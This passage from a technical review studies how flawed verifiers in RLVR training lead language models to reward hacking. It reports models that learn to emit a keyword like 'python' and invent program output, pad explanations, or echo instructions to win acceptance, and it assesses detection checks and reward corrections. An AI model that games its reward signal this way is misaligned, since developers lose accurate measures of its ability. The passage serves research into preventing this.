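The keyword "python" led to a collapse because it made the model write something that looked like a program and invent its output, instead of calculating step by step. A response can contain the word and still be right, and the checker accepted every right answer, so a perfectly accurate policy would also have earned the maximum reward. As with the copied hint, both strategies earned the same reward, and training reached the inaccurate one.

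A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When "python" got an answer accepted only 80% of the time, always being right earned more than relying on the keyword. Training was much slower than with a perfect verifier but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps of decline. At 50%, neither model exploited the keyword, and both learned almost as fast as in clean training.

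The initial FPR predicted the damage poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. This lowered the initial FPR but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to one-sided errors, which reward the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

### When does a model learn the pattern?

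To predict which patterns cause harm, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain pattern t

The true advantage is the GRPO advantage that a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if responses with the pattern are right more often than the other responses to the same questions, and negative if they are right less often.

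They measured C(t) for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. For each of about 60 phrases, they then trained a model with a checker that accepted any response containing it. Four of these phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
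| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and learning stalled once nearly every response contained them. When the conditional advantage was negative, a phrase's initial frequency mattered more. Rarer phrases tended to disappear as the model learned to answer correctly, while common ones earned enough reward early on to dominate the responses. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering.

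The same verifier can therefore harm one model and leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so the FPR stayed at zero and the model learned as it would have with a perfect verifier. But conditional advantage does not give a precise threshold, because the last two phrases in the table differ in frequency by only a factor of about two.

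### Errors fixed to a question

Errors can also depend on the question and the answer together. Suppose 10 of 100 answer keys are wrong and never change. A policy that is always right gets an average reward of 0.9, because the verifier rejects its answers to those 10 questions. A policy that reproduces every key, including the mistakes, gets 1. If the verifier instead used a random wrong key on a tenth of all checks, the FPR and FNR could be the same, but the policy would have no fixed mistakes to learn.

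On a question whose key is permanently wrong, the verifier accepts no correct answers, so J equals minus the share of the model's wrong answers that match the key. J is zero if the model never gives the key's answer and negative if it sometimes does. The harm therefore depends on how closely the errors in the key resemble the model's own.

Yang and colleagues compared the two cases. They tested both the keys that the model would almost never match and keys that they replaced during training with wrong answers the model had just given. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks.

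| Share of wrong keys | Keys the model almost never matched | Keys taken from the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Keys that matched the model's mistakes did more harm at every share of wrong keys, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. But the gap was irregular. It was 6.3 points with 10% wrong keys and only 0.6 with 50%. Unlike real answer keys, these keys also tracked the model's current mistakes.

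Accuracy on questions with wrong keys at first rose about as fast as on the others, but it fell behind later in training. Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise to shared parameters, which let learning from the correct keys carry over.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were wrong from the start and stayed the same. They took the wrong labels from the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, where the same model had generated them. About 16% of these turned out to be correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed those before training, which left 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels.

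The model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. Yet its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high, because the keys rewarded answers it already tended to give. Averaged over the benchmarks, the score gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

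J was zero or negative on all of these training questions, but the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and it beat the untrained model on a single attempt. With several attempts per problem, its score was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. Learning the recorded mistakes evidently does not teach a model to answer wrongly in general, but it can make its answers less varied.

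Human errors had a comparable effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A weak test suite also makes the same mistake every time, but Zhang found almost no loss of ability from training with one. The experiment used GRPO to train two groups of models on 250 MBPP programming tasks, one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a different set of about 105 per task. Each group had five 400-step runs, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, with 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss.

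The weak tests raised the average training reward by 8.4 points compared with the stronger ones. On 292 problems outside the training set, the models trained with the weak tests were 0.2 points less accurate, and the upper confidence limit of 0.75 points was well within the margin. The extra reward therefore came from easier tests, not a change in ability.

The models also did not learn to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 in a longer run. On the task that produced the most such errors, the 55 programs that were really wrong all differed from one another. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs.

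A likely reason is that these errors had no common feature. The word "python" works on every question, but a program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task doesn't help on the next. Correct and wrongly accepted programs in the same group also received the same reward, so the reward didn't favour the wrong ones.

The experiment could only have detected limited harm. Training with either set of tests improved accuracy on the held-out MBPP problems by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement to lose. The models were also small, and a stronger model or a longer run might find exploits that these did not.

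### Checking the condition

Verifier errors that depend on more than correctness can cause harm, but do not always. A developer can test for this dependence by comparing error rates across features of the responses, separately for correct and incorrect ones. These features might include length, format, language, common phrases and, for numerical problems, distance from the true answer. The comparison requires a sample of the policy's own responses and a trustworthy judgment of whether each is right, for example from human experts or a more thorough set of tests.

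If the noise is class-conditional, the verifier should accept incorrect responses at the same rate regardless of their other features, apart from chance variation, and the same applies to correct responses. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of 400 incorrect responses, but 28% of the longest 200 and 12% of the shortest 200. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 16-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The verifier with the phrase would accept 100% of incorrect responses that contain the phrase and 0% of those that don't, although its overall FPR is 2%.

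If the verifier accepts some kind of incorrect response more often than every kind of correct one, the policy that earns the most reward gives incorrect responses. Grouping responses by question can reveal a faulty answer key, which makes the verifier reject every correct answer to a question. If acceptance rates differ only between questions, and J is positive on each, the problem is the milder one of unequal weights across questions.

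*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related check before training. Models explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and a program calculated exactly which facts mattered. The check measured selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher. A verifier that did not penalize irrelevant facts had a selection error of 0.21. When a model was trained with it, the model padded its explanations, and their true quality fell from 0.73 to between 0.64 and 0.67. Training with an exact verifier raised quality to 0.87 on average. A verifier that confused related facts had a selection error of 0.03, and quality rose to 0.81 and 0.84 in two runs.

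However, selection error did not separate systematic from random errors. Random mistakes in reading which facts the model had cited gave a selection error of 0.14 at one noise level and did about as much damage as the padding. The damage also varied, from 0.22 in the original experiment to between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs with different software and models.

None of these checks works with the verifier's verdicts alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and no one can tell the cases apart from its records.

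The developer needs to repeat the comparison during training because the policy changes. A phrase that appears in one in a thousand wrong responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 of them, yet it may become common later. Testing many features produces false alarms, about one for every 20 features at the usual 5% level, so the developer should retest any suspicious feature on new responses.

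## Can the error rates be measured and the reward corrected?

A developer can estimate both error rates by checking a few hundred responses by hand, then use them to convert a verifier's pass rate into true accuracy and to compute a corrected reward whose average equals the true reward. But if the rates are the same for every prompt, the corrected reward ranks policies in the same order as the raw reward. Correction can therefore help only in special cases, and the reported gains are hard to explain.

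### Estimating J from checked responses

Suppose that human markers collect 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses, and the verifier accepts 180 of the correct ones and 40 of the incorrect ones. The estimated FNR is 0.1, the FPR is 0.2 and J is 0.70. J is a difference between two independent proportions, so their variances add:

standard error of J = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.035

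The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 0.07. Halving it takes four times as many responses.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove a more cautious result. To keep the relative error of J below δ with probability 1 − η, it is enough to check

2 × ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

responses of each kind. For a J of 0.7, a 10% error and 95% confidence, that is about 1,790 of each. The simple calculation reaches the same precision with 200, but it is an approximation, while the bound holds for any pair of rates and any sample size.

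Both calculations assume that the verifier errs independently on each response. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, eight responses to one question give as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones, and the margin of 0.07 grows to 0.15. Checking one response per question avoids this loss.

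Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training. This can require checking many responses. If the policy is right 5% of the time, finding 200 correct responses means checking about 4,000.

El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this work by creating the wrong answers themselves. They set aside 20% of the GSM8K training questions and changed numbers in half of the correct answers, which gives 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1, they report an FPR of 0.2157 and an FNR of 0.3235. Artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own, so the FPR during training could be different. The sample may also have been smaller than they state, because no whole number out of 747 gives either rate, while 22/102 and 33/102 match them to four decimal places.

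Wang and colleagues estimate the rates without hand-checking, by inferring the true reward from repeated noisy observations of the same action in the same state. In the running example, the majority of five verdicts is wrong for 5.8% of incorrect responses and 0.9% of correct ones. A majority vote fails when either of the verifier's error rates is above one half, even if J is positive. Repetition also doesn't help with an ordinary checker, because it returns the same verdict every time.

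### True accuracy from the pass rate

The expected verifier reward is FPR + Js, so a known pass rate v gives the true accuracy:

s = (v − FPR) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the running example, a pass rate of 62% means an accuracy of (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60%.

Dividing by J also magnifies the uncertainty. With 1,000 responses, a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points on the pass rate becomes 4.3 points on the estimated accuracy. If the error rates are estimated from the sample of 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses, their uncertainty raises the margin to 6.4 points.

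The formula gives the right accuracy only if the error rates used in it are still correct. In the previous section's simulation of a phrase that wins acceptance, the initial FPR and J were 0.02 and 0.88. After 50 rounds, the pass rate was 99%, and the formula with those initial values gives an accuracy of 110%, while the true accuracy was 13%. An impossible estimate like this shows that the rates have changed. But after five rounds, the formula gives 98% when the true accuracy was 91%, and because 98% is a possible accuracy, the estimate alone doesn't reveal the error.

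### Rechecking rejected answers

Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training with an "appeals mechanism", in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10% of the rejected answers.

The share of rejections that are mistaken is not the FNR. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, but this figure also depends on how many responses were wrong in the first place. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer and a share f of its rejections are mistaken, then

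FNR = (1 − v) f / [ v + (1 − v) f ]

The rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 had an FNR of 0.104 and an FPR of zero. For a policy with 50% accuracy, it would accept 44.8% of responses, and 9.4% of its rejections would be mistaken. Applying the formula to these figures gives the original FNR of 0.104.

The rechecking model makes mistakes too. The language-model verifier from the same tests had an FPR of 0.336 and an FNR of 0.162. If its errors were independent of the checker's, it would accept 38% of the answers the checker rejected, and most of those it accepted would be wrong. Treating its verdicts as correct would give an FNR of 0.32 for the checker, three times the true value. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the 38% first recovers the true share of correct answers among those rejected, 9.4%.

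### The backward correction

The same formula, applied to individual verdicts, gives the corrected reward behind Wang and colleagues' sample bound:

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / J

Since the average of r̃ for a given response is FPR + J r*, the average of r̂ is

(FPR + J r* − FPR) / J = r*

The corrected reward is therefore unbiased. In the running example, a correct response receives 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one receives 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.

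Natarajan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013 for flipped labels. Wang and colleagues extended it to several reward levels by multiplying the levels by the inverse of the confusion matrix. El Mansouri and colleagues applied it to RLVR, as did Cai and colleagues, who call it the backward correction.

The corrected reward is right on average but more variable. Its variance is FNR(1 − FNR) / J² for a correct response and FPR(1 − FPR) / J² for an incorrect one. Under symmetric noise the two are equal:

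| Error rate | J | Value of an acceptance | Value of a rejection | Variance for one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

Wang and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the raw and corrected rewards to reduce the variance while accepting some bias. With two reward levels and one pair of error rates, however, this changes only the scale. Both rewards are linear functions of the same verdict, so any such average has the same signal-to-noise ratio.

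### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, does not try to recover the true reward. It changes the weight of each response's ∇ log π so that the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, and it needs only the FNR. The following weights achieve this:

weight = FNR if the verifier accepts the response, and FNR − 1 if it rejects it

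For a correct response, the average weight is

(1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0

and for an incorrect one it is

FPR × FNR + (1 − FPR) × (FNR − 1) = −J

In the running example, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, and they average 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for incorrect ones. The average update therefore pushes the model away from incorrect responses, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities sum to one. Adding J (0.7 here) to every weight would leave the average update unchanged and turn the averages into J and 0, which is J times the true reward, so the average update is J times the clean gradient. The FPR affects only the length of this update, so the method doesn't need to know the FPR.

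| Reward or weight | Accepted | Rejected | Average if correct | Average if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Backward correction | 1.14 | −0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.7 |

These forward weights are the raw verdict minus a constant baseline of 1 − FNR. Subtracting a constant does not change the average gradient, so even a badly wrong estimate of the FNR would not change the direction of training.

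The baseline does affect the variance. For the earlier one-parameter policy with 30% accuracy, the ratio of the average gradient to its standard deviation is 0.81 with the forward weights and 0.54 with the backward correction, both without a further baseline. The backward correction would therefore need 2.3 times as many responses for the same precision, which may partly explain why Cai and colleagues found the forward version more stable under heavy noise. If the trainer also subtracts the mean reward, both ratios become 0.74.

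### When can correction change the result?

For plain policy gradient with constant error rates, the backward correction multiplies the average gradient by 1/J. Dividing the learning rate by J has the same effect on the average update, and neither method adds information.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction. If the verifier accepts three responses out of eight, the corrected rewards are 1.14 and −0.29, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives 1.29 and −0.77, the same advantages as without the correction. Gupta and Joshi therefore note that a correction must come after group normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues instead correct the rewards first and then divide by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation. That estimate is unreliable in small groups. With an FPR of 0.3, an FNR of 0.4 and four acceptances out of five, the estimated variance is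 −0.67, and the trainer has to replace it with a small positive number.

If J is negative, the correction reverses every verdict, as it should. An error in estimating J only changes the scale of the reward, unless the estimate has the wrong sign. The correction would then train the model towards wrong answers. For example, if the verifier accepts 52.5% of correct responses and 47.5% of incorrect ones, J is 0.05, and a sample of 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses has a 16% chance of giving a negative estimate.

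Correction can also help when training includes a fixed KL penalty, although multiplying the penalty by J does the same.

The case for correction is stronger when error rates differ between prompts. In an earlier example, the verifier had a J of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, and the less accurate policy earned the higher reward. Correcting each prompt with its own rates restores the true average rewards of 0.65 and 0.60. But dividing by 0.3 multiplies the variance on the second prompt by 11, and each type of prompt needs its own calibration sample. With 20 types and 400 responses each, someone would have to check 8,000 responses. El Mansouri and colleagues leave these finer estimates to future work.

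Correction helps most clearly when the agent receives a reward at every step, because with an uncorrected FPR the agent earns more reward by taking more steps. For the earlier program-repair agents, correction changes the average total rewards from 2.0 and 1.1 to the true values, 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues report that on five Atari games, where the agent receives a reward at each step, correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

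### Measured gains in language models

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with three reward models, using the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Task | Reward model | J | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% | 4.5 |
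| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% | 6.7 |
| Programming (APPS) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% | 1.5 |
| Programming (APPS) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% | 0.1 |

With injected noise, correcting the reward improved the same algorithm's results in 27 of 28 comparisons, with changes ranging from −1.2 to +15.5 points. At J = 0.7, correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, above the 65.7% it reached with a perfect verifier.

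Gains this consistent are unlikely to be chance alone, but the theory does not explain them. With one pair of rates, correcting the reward is the same as dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying the KL weight by J. Neither change should matter much here, because El Mansouri and colleagues used a version of Adam and a KL weight of only 0.01. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. They report no uncorrected run with the equivalent learning rate and KL weight, which would show whether the correction does more than change those two settings.

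Their runs with standard GRPO suggest how much results vary by chance. In one condition, they corrected the rewards and then divided by the corrected rewards' own standard deviation. This should give the same advantages as no correction, yet accuracy on GSM8K changed by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points in three comparisons. The 3.7-point drop therefore more likely reflects variation between single runs or some unstated difference in the code, though they interpret it as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too. Dividing by the estimated true standard deviation gave gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points over no correction, which is within that variation.

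Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward with real verifiers. When Cai and colleagues made false negatives depend on the answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. These errors are not class-conditional, so the theory behind the correction does not guarantee this improvement.

### Wrong keys that match the model's mistakes

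The forward correction failed on answer keys that repeated the model's own errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang made half of the keys wrong in this way and gave the method the true noise rates. It was no more robust than GRPO, and neither were the other four newer algorithms they tested. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys. These runs had no KL penalty, which removes one way a correction could have helped.

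The FNR is 0 for questions with a right key and 1 for questions with a wrong key, so an average of 0.5 describes neither kind. A correction that treats all questions alike cannot separate the reliable verdicts from the unreliable ones. A trainer who knew the rates for each question would also know which keys were wrong and could remove or repair them.

Human annotation errors led to the same result. On the database-query task, Zhu and Kang set the noise rate to 62%, the share of examples they had corrected by hand. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected examples. GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the forward correction than with ordinary GRPO on the same flawed data. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys.

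Changing the verdicts can add information that rescaling can't. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that reconsiders a rule-based checker's rejections. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. However, the second verifier must rarely accept wrong answers. If the language-model verifier from the MATH-500 tests could overturn the rule-based checker's rejections, and their errors were independent, the FNR would fall from 0.104 to 0.017 but the FPR would rise from 0 to 0.336, so J would drop from 0.90 to 0.65.
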